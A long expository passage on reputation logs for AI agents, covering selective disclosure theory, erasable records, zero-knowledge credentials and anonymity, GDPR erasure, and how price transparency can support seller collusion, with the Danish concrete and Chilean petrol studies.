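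The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published versions of this *unraveling* argument in 1981. It works for any number of different records. If agents with unequal records stay silent, their partners assume each one is average for the group, so the best agent would rather prove that it is above average.

The argument depends on four assumptions:

- Agents can prove their records. If they could only make claims, everyone would claim 90%.
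- Disclosure costs nothing.
- Partners know that the agent has a record to show.
- Partners treat silence as a bad sign.

Signed entries in a log satisfy the first assumption. The other three can fail.

### Agents that may have nothing to show

A new agent has no record, and an agent with a bad record can withhold it and pretend to be new, so others can't tell the difference. Ronald Dye analysed this kind of uncertainty in 1985. Suppose half of all agents have no record, and the others have cooperation rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Agents without a record behave like the rest, so they cooperate half the time on average. Agents that have a record withhold it if their cooperation rate is below some cutoff t.

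The silent group then consists of the half of the population that has no record, with an average of 1/2, and a share t/2 that is hiding one, with an average of t/2. A partner's estimate of a silent agent is

(1/2 · 1/2 + t/2 · t/2) / (1/2 + t/2) = (1 + t²)/(2(1 + t)).

An agent at the cutoff does equally well whether it shows or hides its record, so t must equal this estimate. That gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, or t = √2 − 1, which is about 0.41. Unraveling stops there, and 41% of the agents that have a record hide it. Agents that really are new are worse off, because partners expect them to cooperate 41% of the time instead of 50%.

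If a share q of agents has no record, the same calculation gives t = √q/(1 + √q).

| Agents with no record | Others stay silent below | Silent agents that are hiding a record |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 90% |

A few newcomers are therefore enough to hide the worst agents. The new agents would like to prove that they are withholding nothing, but as the legal scholar Scott Peppet notes in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), proving that one lacks information is often impossible. Readers may also not know that evidence exists. Peppet notes that restaurants seldom published their health inspection reports before the law required it, apparently because diners did not realise that restaurants had them.

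### Costly disclosure and lenient readers

Suppose that disclosing a record lowers an agent's payoff by as much as a 20-point drop in its partner's estimate would. In the example with three records, agents with a 90% record still disclose, because the 70 they are left with is more than they would get by staying silent. Agents with a 60% record would be left with 40 if they disclosed and get 45 if they don't, so they stay silent and unraveling ends after one step.

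Disclosing a log entry is technically easy, since an inclusion proof takes only a few hundred bytes. The main drawback is lost privacy, because an entry may reveal, for example, which suppliers the hospital uses. Peppet cites a study of eBay car auctions in which sellers readily posted cheap evidence such as photographs but disclosed less as the cost rose.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of whether people draw the right conclusion when information is withheld. Senders chose whether to share private information with receivers. They disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, at least without repeated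 feedback.

When some partners assume that a silent agent is average, agents with poor records gain by hiding them. Suppose every agent has a record of how often it cooperates, the records are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all partners make this assumption. The other half expect a silent agent to match the average of those that stay silent. Agents then stay silent if their record is below a cutoff t, where t = 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · t/2, which gives t = 1/3. The lenient partners expect silent agents to cooperate half the time, but these agents cooperate one time in six on average. A program that reads records can treat silence sceptically every time if its developer writes in that rule.

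Even a sceptical reader may not know how bad to assume an agent's withheld records are. Peppet reports that Alan Mathios studied salad dressings sold before American law required nutrition labels, and found that low-fat dressings carried labels while fattier ones often did not. Fat content has no natural upper limit, so the fattiest unlabelled dressings could pass for moderately fatty ones. The number of agreements an agent has broken has no upper limit either, unless partners know how many agreements it made.

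### Numbered entries against a wallet of credentials

A *credential* is a signed statement that its subject keeps and shows on request, such as a client's receipt for a completed job. Suppose an agent keeps its receipts in a digital wallet and has broken three of its ten deals. It can show only the receipts for the seven it honored, and its partner cannot distinguish it from an agent that made seven deals and honored them all.

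If the same ten entries are numbered in a log, the latest signed checkpoint commits the operator to a total of ten. The agent can refuse to open entries 4, 7 and 9, but its partner knows they exist and can assume all three are bad, because the agent would open a good one. The unraveling argument thus applies to each entry separately, and the worst possible record is ten broken agreements.

The total also lets a new agent prove that it has no entries, so partners no longer confuse it with agents that are hiding theirs.

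Both proofs fail if an owner can keep two logs and show the better one, or give an old agent a new name, so the total should cover everything logged for the same verified principal. Numbering also cannot reveal deals that are missing from the log because the parties never submitted them or the operator dropped them.

### What happens when agents can erase entries

Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, works out the long-term effect of selective records. In each round, players in a very large population pair off to play a prisoner's dilemma, and each action adds an entry to the player's record. Before the next round, a player can erase any of its entries. Its new partner sees the remaining entries, but not how long the player has been active or what it erased. After each round, a fixed share of players leaves permanently and newcomers replace them.

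Pei proves that if players live long enough, they almost never cooperate. A player can always erase its latest entry and enter the next round with its previous record. No action can therefore worsen its prospects, and it cooperates only if doing so improves them.

An agent's prospects can improve only a limited number of times. If b = 3, c = 1, and a long-lived agent values income in the next round at 0.9 of income now, its future is worth between 0 and 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 units. Helping costs 1 unit now, so it has to raise the value of the agent's future from the next round on by at least 1/0.9 = 1.11 units. On average this can happen at most 27 times in the agent's life. An agent with 10,000 interactions therefore helps in at most 0.27% of them.

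This result reverses the usual lesson that agents with longer futures cooperate more. A longer life gives an agent more rounds in which to cheat but doesn't increase how much its prospects can improve. The result also holds for very patient agents if their lives are long enough.

Erasable records also make strategic complementarity (g < l) hinder cooperation, although it supports cooperation when actions-only records are complete. An agent with the best possible prospects has nothing further to gain and can erase any bad entry, so it always defects. A good record is worth earning only if partners treat this agent better than others. But when g < l, an agent loses more by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator, so partners are less willing to cooperate with this agent than with any other. Agents therefore have no reason to earn a good record.

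Pei finds that when records show only actions, players always defect if g ≤ l, in every equilibrium that survives small random differences in their payoffs. This includes the donation game, where g = l. A record that the hospital could edit would therefore not support its favour to the clinic.

When g > l, some cooperation is possible. Players without a good entry are *juniors*, and players with at least one are *seniors*. Seniors always defect. Juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other, because one cooperative act makes them seniors. With g = 1, l = 0.5 and players who value the next round at 0.99 of the present one, apart from the risk of leaving, Pei's equations give these results:

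| Average number of interactions in a player's life | Share of actions that are cooperative |
|---|---|
| 2 | 38% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0% (the arrangement breaks down) |

The longer players live, the more of them are seniors, and the fewer are juniors who can reward the seniors. Even the cooperation in the first row consists largely of seniors exploiting juniors.

The findings change if players can add entries but not erase them. Long-lived players still almost never cooperate if records contain errors, but complementarity then helps players with moderately long lives. A platform could also wipe some records at random, which in effect shortens players' lives. But Pei proves that if players can erase entries, average cooperation stays under a fixed limit below 100%, however many records the platform wipes.

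These results arise because observers cannot see how many interactions took place, which is also true on review sites. In the 2024 working version of the paper, Pei points out that Yelp shows how many ratings a restaurant has received but not how many people ate there. Pei also cites research finding that only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative, although far more buyers were dissatisfied, and that sales depended mostly on the number of good reviews.

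A wallet of credentials works the same way, and the result also holds for players who choose separately for each partner which entries to show. A numbered log does not fit the model, because an agent that hides its latest entry leaves a visible gap. The agent cannot return to its earlier record, so its prospects can get worse, and the conditions for complete records apply again.

Players may also hide what their partners did. Pei describes a 2016 model by Ali and Miller in which players choose whether to reveal how earlier partners behaved. Players have reasons to conceal past offences, so forgiving offenders sustains more cooperation in the model than permanently excluding them.

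### When voluntary disclosure becomes compulsory

If the log makes every gap visible, agents keep the right to withhold entries but lose most of the benefit. Peppet raises this objection to giving people control over their own data. For instance, an American car insurer offered drivers a discount of up to 25% for good driving recorded by a monitor in the car. Once careful drivers accept, the insurer can suspect those who decline and charge a driver who only wanted privacy as much as a bad driver.

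Agents as a group may gain nothing from disclosing. If all three kinds of agent in the first example stay silent, partners rate each at 60%. If all disclose, the ratings are 90%, 60% and 30%, which still average 60%. Agents rated 90% gain as much as agents rated 30% lose, and all three kinds have given up their privacy.

But this calculation treats past conduct as fixed. If nobody disclosed anything, agents with a 90% record would have no reason to keep cooperating. The case for disclosure therefore depends on what partners need to see to deter cheating, which may be much less than the full entries.

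Peppet compares three kinds of legal limit:

| Rule | American example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Don't ask | Employers may not ask job applicants about disabilities | Applicants with favourable facts volunteer them, so silence still counts against the rest |
| Don't tell | Banks may not discuss the results of official examinations | A general ban on talking about oneself would be hard to justify, and people find other signals |
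| Don't use | Health insurers may not use genetic information | Legislators find it hard to pass, and regulators find it hard to enforce |

Peppet considers "don't use" rules the most effective. The rule that old marks no longer count is one of these, and readers can enforce it for favours but not for purchases. Any other "don't use" rule on a shared log would have the same limit.

Peppet also mentions a proposal for presidents to keep encrypted diaries that they cannot open during their lifetime, so nobody could hold their silence against them. A log could treat confidential content the same way. If only the client can decrypt the details of a job, the agent's failure to show them reveals nothing about the agent.

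A workable rule lets agents withhold the content of entries but not their number or outcome. Partners of the hospital's agent might see that it answered 40 of 42 requests, but not who asked or what about. If it refused the other two because the requesters had bad records, it can open those two entries to show that the refusals were justified. This still exposes the two requesters, which the agent could avoid if it had a way to prove that a refusal was justified without opening the entry.

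Disclosure can also harm an agent that has done nothing wrong. Unraveling depends on a good agent wanting its partner to know the truth about it. A supplier that could read the hospital's purchase history might learn the highest price the hospital would accept and charge that price. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses such cases, where the informed party would not want to be fully known. In some equilibria that party ends up worse off than if it had no evidence to disclose. A log that lets agents open their purchase records may therefore hurt some of them even if opening them is optional.

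### Disclosing only to agents that reciprocate

An agent may be willing to open its entries if it knows how its partner will respond. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the brink of war. The first country offers to divide a disputed territory but does not know whether the second is strong or weak. A strong second country could prevent a war by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the first country could attack. If the first country thinks the second is unlikely enough to be strong, a strong second country keeps the inspectors out and war follows, even though both would be better off settling.

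When two companies' agents trade with each other, each could prove from its log that it is a reliable buyer. But the same entries would show when its company runs short of stock, and the other agent could use this to raise prices.

DiGiovanni and Clifton let each party commit to a rule that depends on the other's rule. An agent might commit to open its entries and deal at the agreed price if the other agent is committed to do the same, and otherwise to open nothing and respond in the way that hurts the other agent most. They prove that every feasible outcome is then an equilibrium if it gives each party at least what it could secure against such punishment. These include the efficient ones, in which no party could do better without another doing worse. The threat works in general only if the punished party learns nothing, so disclosure has to be conditional. If agents disclosed first, a cheat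 would already have the information by the time it was punished.

A simple version of the rule leads to an endless loop, because each program's decision depends on the other's. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program disclose and cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and cooperates only if that program discloses and cooperates too. The programs share a random signal, so that copies of the same program take the unconditional step together and the simulations eventually stop. A program that cheats can exploit this step, but it gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff if ε is 1%.

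Using the method requires more openness than most companies would accept. An agent has to convince its partner that the code it shows is the code that controls it, and showing the code may itself reveal the private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of both agents in a sealed environment where they can inspect each other. The copies could report only the agreed actions and disclosures, and the environment would delete its contents if either tried to send out anything else. They acknowledged in 2023 that AI systems were not yet transparent enough for this, and that agents from different developers might not understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also objects that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical.

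The second country would have less need for any of this if it could prove its strength without revealing its weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton find that such partial disclosure is sometimes, but not always, enough for an efficient outcome. For two agents negotiating a purchase, partial disclosure would mean proving that they pay their bills without revealing what they bought or when.

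## Proving a good record without revealing it

An agent that can only show its log entries in full has to give up its privacy to prove that it is reliable. Cryptographers have developed ways to prove facts about the entries, such as how many agreements an agent has broken, without showing them. An agent can prove good conduct this way fairly easily, but it is harder to make an anonymous agent admit bad conduct.

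### What an open log gives away

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that an agent's activity on a blockchain reveals its owner's intentions, holdings and trading strategy. Payments made with x402 reveal more, because every payment request contains the address of what the agent is buying, a description and a reason. *Hardening x402* (2026) notes that the agent sends all three unencrypted to the seller and to the company that settles the payment. The public blockchain shows less, but *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identified the true payers behind x402 payments from on-chain data and graphed who had paid whom.

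Replacing names with random-looking addresses offers limited protection. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists clues that researchers use to identify owners, including the amounts, frequency and timing of payments and the reuse of addresses. If a hospital's agent buys test kits every Monday in quantities that match a public tender, observers can link its address to the hospital. If an agent books medical appointments for someone, the list of clinics and dates can reveal that person's illness.

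### Anonymous credentials

In 1982, David Chaum proposed *blind signatures* for untraceable payments. A bank signs a digital coin without seeing its serial number, so when a shop deposits the coin, the bank can confirm its signature but cannot tell whose coin it was.

In 2001, Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published an efficient system for *anonymous credentials*. The holder receives a signed statement once and can then prove repeatedly that it has one without showing the signature, so nobody can link one use to another.

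*Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023) describes the practical difficulties of credentials that prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. Experts had to design the cryptography by hand, and existing systems had trouble revoking credentials at scale and tying them to the hardware of ordinary phones. With general-purpose proofs, a developer writes a condition as a program, and the proof shows that hidden data satisfy it, so the condition can cover a whole history.

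### Proving 200 entries and fewer than five defections

Suppose the pharmacy's agent helps only agents that have at least 200 entries, fewer than K = 5 defections, and nothing left out. The clinic's agent has 212 entries and three defections. It can prove the first two conditions as follows:

1. The agent keeps a private file with its number of entries, its number of defections and a random serial number. The log stores only a *commitment* to the file, a short value computed from the file and some random data. The commitment reveals nothing about the file, but the agent cannot later claim that the file said something else.
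2. The agent sends the pharmacy a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement is that the agent knows a file with at least 200 entries and fewer than five defections, and that the log's hash tree contains a commitment to this file. The agent uses an ordinary inclusion proof as one of the hidden inputs, so the pharmacy cannot see which commitment is meant.
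3. The agent reveals the file's serial number, called a *nullifier*, and adds a commitment to a new version of the file with a new serial number. The log rejects any serial number it has seen before.

Without the nullifier, an agent with five defections could go back to an earlier version of its file that showed three. Nullifiers come from private payments, where they stop someone from spending the same money twice. *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) adapted them to reputations.

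### Making an anonymous agent accept a bad mark

The nullifier does not stop an agent from leaving a defection out of its file. People who receive private payments want to collect them, but an agent has no reason to collect a bad mark. The log's operator cannot add the mark either, because nobody knows which commitment belongs to the agent that defected. Older methods for revoking anonymous credentials do not help, since they require the authority to know the holder's key.

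Research on *anonymous blocklisting* began with the simpler task of banning a user without finding out who it is. In a system called BLAC, every action leaves a random-looking token derived from the user's secret key, and a service bans the user by putting the token on a list. On each visit, users prove for every token on the list that their key did not produce it. The work therefore grows with the number of banned tokens, even for users who rarely visit.

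PEREA, another system, asks users to prove only that none of their own last n tokens are on the list, where n has to be the same for everyone. If a user could act more than n times before a moderator reviewed the first action, the proof would no longer cover the token from that action. The service therefore has to limit how often everyone acts or halt the system until the moderators catch up.

Shih and colleagues store the unreviewed actions in the user's private file, so each user checks only as many as it has. Applied to the clinic and the pharmacy, their method works like this:

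1. Before the deal, the clinic's agent creates a random *ticket*, adds it to its file and gives it to the pharmacy. A proof shows that the ticket really is in the file.
2. If the clinic's agent breaks the agreement, the pharmacy posts the ticket on a public board with an encrypted instruction, such as "add one defection".
3. Before its next deal, the clinic's agent has to prove that it has recently looked up every open ticket, for example within the last day, and carried out every instruction it found. If it skips one, it cannot produce the proof.

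Only the party that received a ticket can post an instruction for it. The agent may ignore a garbled instruction, so a malicious partner cannot use one to lock the account. Instructions posted after a ticket expires have no effect.

The clinic's agent can now prove all three conditions in one message. The pharmacy learns that some account in the log satisfies them, but not which one, whether it has 200 entries or 20,000, or who its partners were. The pharmacy still has to trust several things:

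- **The setup.** The proof system that Shih and colleagues use needs a one-time setup that generates a secret. Anyone who kept the secret could forge proofs.
- **A single public board.** If a dishonest operator gave one agent its own version of the board, any proof based on that version would identify the agent. Witnesses can catch this as they catch other split views.
- **The partners.** A partner can post a false complaint. Shih and colleagues note that a program can also hold a ticket, so a program could post the defection automatically when a deadline passes without a signed answer.
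- **The entries.** A proof that an agent has 200 ratings would be valid but worthless if the ratings were as unsupported as most of those in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*.

Tickets work for broken agreements, but when the hospital's agent ignores the clinic's request, the two have made no agreement, so the clinic has no ticket to post. To solve this, the system could require every agent that wants help to deposit some tickets in advance, which others could post if it ignored them. The hospital's agent could still stay out of the system, but it would then have no record to show when it needed help.

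### The cost for slow and fast agents

Shih and colleagues measured their prototype on an eight-core desktop computer. If the board has room for about four billion tickets, an agent needs 0.37 seconds to prove that it meets the conditions. When it checks open tickets in batches, each additional ticket adds about 0.34 seconds. The server verifies a proof in 2.8 milliseconds, and no message is larger than 748 bytes.

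This overhead would be negligible for an agent that makes one deal a week. An agent that makes one deal every two seconds creates 43,200 tickets a day. It would spend about four and a half hours a day proving its standing and another four hours checking each ticket once. The server handled 268 requests per second, so it could serve at most about 540 such agents. Shih and colleagues expect a large gain from verifying proofs in batches.

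How long tickets stay open matters even more. Shih and colleagues suggest keeping them open for one day on Wikipedia, where editors undo 90% of rejected edits within five hours. The clinic learns whether a delivery estimate was honest only when the goods arrive, perhaps 30 days later. With 30-day tickets, the fast agent would have 1.3 million open at any time, and checking them all once would take five days. It would therefore have to check less often, and its partners would see its defections later.

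### Which judgement norms a proof can apply

A count of defections fits a threshold rule like GrimK because the proof only has to compare one hidden number with K. A lifetime limit eventually excludes every long-lived agent, but the count in the private file can decay over time. Suppose it rises by 1 with each defection and falls by 0.03 with each new entry, though never below zero. An honest agent that fails 2% of the time keeps a low count. One that fails 5% of the time gains 0.02 per entry on average and passes a limit of 20 after about 1,000 entries.

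But one-way favours like the hospital's need a contextual norm, so the proof also has to cover whether a refused partner was in good standing. The hospital's agent could prove that by revealing the partner's record, but the partner has a claim to privacy too.

The partner can supply the missing context itself. Suppose the clinic's agent has to attach a proof of good standing to every request. When the hospital's agent refuses a request, its count rises by one if the proof was valid and stays the same if there was no valid proof. The log stores only whether the proof was valid, and the clinic remains anonymous. Nobody has to trace a chain of earlier refusals, because the clinic's own count reflects how it treated its partners. Newcomers could not yet prove good standing, so others could refuse them without penalty, as they can when newcomers owe dues.

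The drawback is that everyone has to use the same norm, because the count already includes verdicts that readers can't undo. Readers also can't ask a language model to judge the wording of entries they never see.

Hidden records also weaken the defences against Sybil identities. Payment-backed scores such as Anduin's depend on a public graph of who has paid whom. Ling and colleagues used such a graph to estimate how much x402 business on Base was genuine. They showed that only $187,861 reached a service they could name, and that at most $20.3 million, 46% of the total value, was not provably manufactured. If everyone had hidden their payments, outsiders could not have worked out either figure.

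### One hidden record per owner

An owner with two private files would show the better one. The log can prevent this with another nullifier, a tag computed from the owner's identity credential and the name of the log. When an owner registers, it proves that it holds a credential and reveals the tag. If the same owner registers again, the tag is the same and the log rejects the registration. The owner's tag on another log would be different, so nobody could link the two accounts.

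This requires a credential that each owner can get only once. A *personhood credential* is an anonymous credential that an issuer gives to each eligible person at most once. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) compares several ways to establish that someone is a distinct person. World, a private operator, scans people's irises. Idena used tests that everyone had to take at the same time, but some people rented out their keys to others. The European Union requires member states to offer a digital identity wallet whose identity data must be unique within each country. The wallet rules also define identity data for companies and other legal persons, which would suit owners that are organizations, such as hospitals, better than iris scans would.

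Porcelli proposes giving each person a limited number of anonymous tokens to spend at websites. A person may let a program use them, so the tokens could limit how many agents one person runs. But they contain no lasting pseudonym, so an agent could not build a record with them. Porcelli also describes a version with a separate pseudonym for each site, which could support a record, but does not consider it ready to deploy.

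The agent may also be several steps removed from the owner. A hospital might authorise its purchasing department, which authorises an agent, which starts another agent for a single order. With *delegatable* anonymous credentials, the last agent can prove that such a chain leads back to a valid owner. According to *PCC* (2026), in every earlier scheme, using such a credential took more work as the chain grew longer. In the early designs, an outside service hired to compute the proof could also see how long the chain was.

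### When the crowd is too small

An anonymous proof hides an agent only among the agents that could have produced it, a group called its *anonymity set*. *The Anonymity Gap* (Guo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured such sets for Railgun and Hinkal, two private payment systems that use commitments and nullifiers. For each of 186,356 withdrawals, it counted the addresses from which the money could have come. The count started with every earlier depositor and excluded those that public data ruled out, such as addresses that had deposited a different currency.

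On average, this shrank the anonymity sets by 40% to 59%. In 3,679 cases (2%), ten or fewer addresses remained, and in 1,228 of those only one did. The proofs revealed nothing. Guo and colleagues did not guess from timing or habits, so an investigator who did might narrow the sets further.

A proof about an agent's record can reveal which agent it is. Suppose 1,000 agents use a log, 50 of them have at least 200 entries, and only one has more than 5,000. Proof of at least 200 entries narrows the field to 50, and proof of more than 5,000 identifies the agent. Readers should therefore not choose their own thresholds, and a log could offer a few fixed levels that many agents reach. The details of a deal can also identify an agent without a signature, as when it asks for a rare drug to be delivered to a small town.

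Shih and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent has to keep a list of its recent deals to check its tickets, so anyone who hacks or subpoenas the agent can link it to those deals. The agent can delete each ticket when it expires, but the longer tickets stay open, the more the list reveals.

Complete anonymity also rules out direct reciprocity. If the pharmacy cannot tell that today's visitor cheated it last week, it cannot use its own notes and must rely entirely on the visitor's proof. A different, fixed pseudonym for each partner would solve this. The pharmacy could then recognise the clinic's agent, but it could not match its notes on that agent with the laboratory's.

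### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased, but an append-only log is designed to keep everything. On 7 July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which advises on how to apply the regulation, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). Under the guidelines, technical impossibility does not excuse a failure to comply. They recommend keeping personal data off the chain where possible and choosing a log with controlled membership, which makes it clearer who is responsible.

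A log can store a stand-in for the data while the data itself and any key or random value are kept elsewhere. The effect of deleting the material kept elsewhere depends on the kind of stand-in.

| What the log stores | After the owner deletes the text and keys held elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Plain text | The text stays in the log and in every copy |
| Encrypted text | Nobody can read it, unless someone kept the key or later breaks the encryption |
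| Plain hash | Anyone can still test guesses against it |
| Hash with a secret key or random value | Nobody can match it to the text, unless someone kept the secret |
| Perfectly hiding commitment | Nobody can recover or recognise the text, unless someone kept the random data behind it |

A plain hash is a poor choice for short entries. If the log stores the hash of a delivery time in days, anyone can hash the numbers from 1 to 365 to find the match. The EDPB considers plain hashes insufficient in general, and it treats encrypted and keyed-hash data as personal data too. It accepts a keyed hash as proof that data exist, but advises against putting hashed or encrypted personal data on a blockchain because they are difficult to erase or correct there.

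After these deletions, the log still contains the public keys that signed the entries. The European Data Protection Board treats a public key as personal data if someone could reasonably link it to a person, and it also applies the retention period to the transactions signed with that key. Every entry in a tamper-evident log has a signature, so deleting only the content is not enough if the agent acts for an identifiable person. Signing each deal with a new key would reduce the problem.

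Erasure also conflicts with the purpose of the log. The EDPB concedes that an anonymised transaction loses its meaning and serves only to verify the remaining ones. If people could use this right to remove defections, their records would be erasable, and in Pei's model long-lived players with erasable records almost never cooperate. A private file reduces the conflict, because the details of each deal can be deleted while the count remains. But a person who had everything erased, including the registration tag, could register again with a clean record. To prevent this, the operator would have to keep the tag and justify doing so as necessary and proportionate.

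EU rules on crypto-assets and money laundering require some businesses to keep transaction data for at least five years. If a program automatically excludes an agent and this seriously affects the person behind it, that person may have a right to human review, regardless of what the log records. The EDPB (2026) report on its public consultation lists objections about immutability, wallet addresses and money-laundering rules, but according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the final guidelines changed very little.

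### What is in use

Most of the systems in use prove who or what someone is. Except where noted, the details come from Porcelli.

| System | What it proves | Standing in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass | That a user solved a challenge or has a genuine device | Cloudflare and Apple use it |
| World | That an account belongs to a distinct person | About 18 million people verified, by its own count |
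| EU identity wallet | That the holder has state-issued identity data | Services that query it must register under rules that apply from 24 December 2026 |
| EU age verification | That the holder is above a certain age | The Commission urged member states to offer it by the end of 2026 |
| ERC-8126 (Cronian and Johnson) | That a provider checked an agent and gave it a risk score | Final Ethereum standard |
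| zk-promises (Shih and colleagues) | That a hidden record meets given conditions | Research prototype |

*ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) extends the ERC-8004 registries. A provider examines an agent's contract, website, wallet and other technical features, and issues zero-knowledge proofs of the results along with a score from 0 to 100. Only the holder of the agent's wallet can see the details. Anyone who relies on the score has to trust the provider, because a proof that it gave a score does not show that it examined anything. The example code in the standard returns "passed" and the same scores for every agent. The checks also concern security, so a well-secured agent that cheats all its partners could still get a good score.

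Of the systems in the table, only zk-promises records how an account has behaved, and it is not ready for use. The published software, *Artiifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025), comes with a warning that it is full of security vulnerabilities and is for performance testing only.

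## Checking that the record does not help sellers collude

In the examples so far, agents have cooperated without harming anyone else. But suppose two suppliers' agents sell the hospital the same test kits. A kit costs either supplier $6, and the hospital buys 100 a day and will pay up to $10 each. If the suppliers compete, the price falls to about $6. If both hold it at $10, each earns $200 a day and the hospital pays about $400 a day more. Either supplier could then nearly double its profit by charging $9.99 and taking the whole order. The temptation to undercut is like the temptation to refuse a favour, so a log that deters agents from cheating their partners can also deter suppliers from cutting prices.

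Sellers that agree to keep prices high form a *cartel* and engage in *collusion*. Collusion is *tacit* if the sellers never discuss it but each expects the others to respond to price cuts.

### How cartels catch members that cut prices

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) argues that a cartel lasts only if it can detect secret discounts, because a member gains by undercutting the others unnoticed. Discounts to many small customers are easy to detect. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about each discount, it has a 63% chance of hearing about at least one of 100 such discounts. Discounts to a few large buyers are harder to detect, except when the buyer is a government that opens sealed bids in public and shows who bid what. Stigler predicted that collusion would work best against buyers that report prices fully and correctly. A public log that includes prices would put every buyer in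 that position.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) examines a cartel whose members see only the market price. The price falls if a member produces too much, but also if demand is weak. The members therefore agree that whenever the price drops below a set trigger, they will all produce as much as they would without an agreement, and return to colluding after a fixed time. In equilibrium nobody cheats, and everyone knows this, but weak demand still sets off price wars, which are needed because cheating would otherwise be profitable. If a log showed each seller's prices, members could tell cheating from weak demand and would not need these costly price wars.

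The two suppliers show how much the speed of detection matters. Suppose one of them undercuts the other, which notices after T days and then charges $6 forever. The cheat earns almost $400 a day for T days and nothing afterwards, while a supplier that sticks to $10 earns $200 a day for as long as it stays in the market. If δ is the chance of another day in business, sticking to $10 is at least as good when

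200/(1 − δ) ≥ 400 · (1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δᵀ ≥ 1/2.

With n sellers, each has a smaller share to protect, and the condition becomes δᵀ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Days until rivals notice a price cut | Two sellers: lowest δ | Expected days in the market | Five sellers: lowest δ | Expected days in the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 7 | 0.906 | 11 | 0.969 | 32 |
| 30 | 0.977 | 44 | 0.993 | 135 |
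| 90 | 0.992 | 130 | 0.998 | 404 |

If the log publishes prices within a day, two suppliers that expect to stay in the market for only two days can keep the price at $10. With a 90-day delay, they would have to expect to stay in the market for 130 days to do the same.

### Two governments that published prices

In October 1993 Denmark's competition authority decided to publish the prices that buyers actually paid for ready-mixed concrete, because it believed that transparency would help them. List prices were already public, but sellers gave individual customers secret discounts that averaged about 25% to 30%. The authority collected invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants in three regions and published each plant's prices after a delay of about three months.

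*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that the average price of the two grades rose by 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by 1.9%. Around Aarhus, four plants raised their prices by 20% to 25% between April and July, just after the first figures came out. Their prices differed from the mean by up to 30% at the start but by only 2% to 4% at the end, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

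Albaek and colleagues looked for other causes of the price rise. Construction was recovering, but the plants had ample spare capacity, and cement had become cheaper. The sample covered nearly the whole market around Aarhus but only half of the plants in the Copenhagen region, where prices rose much less. The lack of prices from before January 1994 and from regions where the authority did not publish them weakens the study. The authority stopped publishing prices in December 1996.

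Albaek and colleagues also explain why the industry had not collected these figures itself. A seller that gives secret discounts has an incentive to lie about them, so members' reports would not have been credible without costly monitoring. A log in which buyers countersign each sale would remove that obstacle.

Chile provides better evidence because its government introduced disclosure in stages. From March 2012, petrol stations around Santiago had to post every price change on a public website within 15 minutes, and the other regions joined between April and July. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2018) compared stations already on the website with stations not yet on it, using prices from six cities between 2010 and 2013. Disclosure raised margins by about 9% on average, and the estimate stayed between 8% and 11% when any one city was left out.

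The effect varied with how much drivers used the information, which Luco measured by the locations of searches made in a smartphone app. Margins rose where few drivers searched and fell where many did. They rose by about 12% in the poorest areas and fell by about 4% in the richest. Luco roughly estimated that the average station earned an extra $27,000 in 2013. A driver could save at least $8 to $38 a year by always choosing the cheapest station nearby. The link with searching is only a correlation. The average effect is also less certain than the number of stations suggests, because the website reached just four groups of regions at different times.

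Disclosure does not always raise prices. Luco cites a study of Italian motorways, where signs showing the prices of nearby stations reduced margins by 20%, and another of Israeli supermarkets, where prices fell several months after they were posted online. In Perth, Australia, petrol stations had to announce the next day's prices, and they took twelve years to learn to coordinate through the announcements.

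AI agents that buy for their owners could compare every price with almost no effort, which would make most markets resemble the Chilean areas where many drivers searched. This may not be enough to prevent collusion. In the two-supplier example, the hospital already knows both prices and always buys from the cheaper supplier, yet the suppliers can still collude if each quickly sees what the other charges.

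### Why some cartels keep secrets

Some cartels keep each member's sales hidden from the others. In the European graphite cartel, members passed round a calculator and each secretly added its own sales, so that everyone saw only the total. In three other cartels, for plasterboard, copper tubes and a type of plastic, members sent their figures to an intermediary that returned only totals. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) argues that cartels may do this because information about rivals also helps a member choose when and how to cheat.

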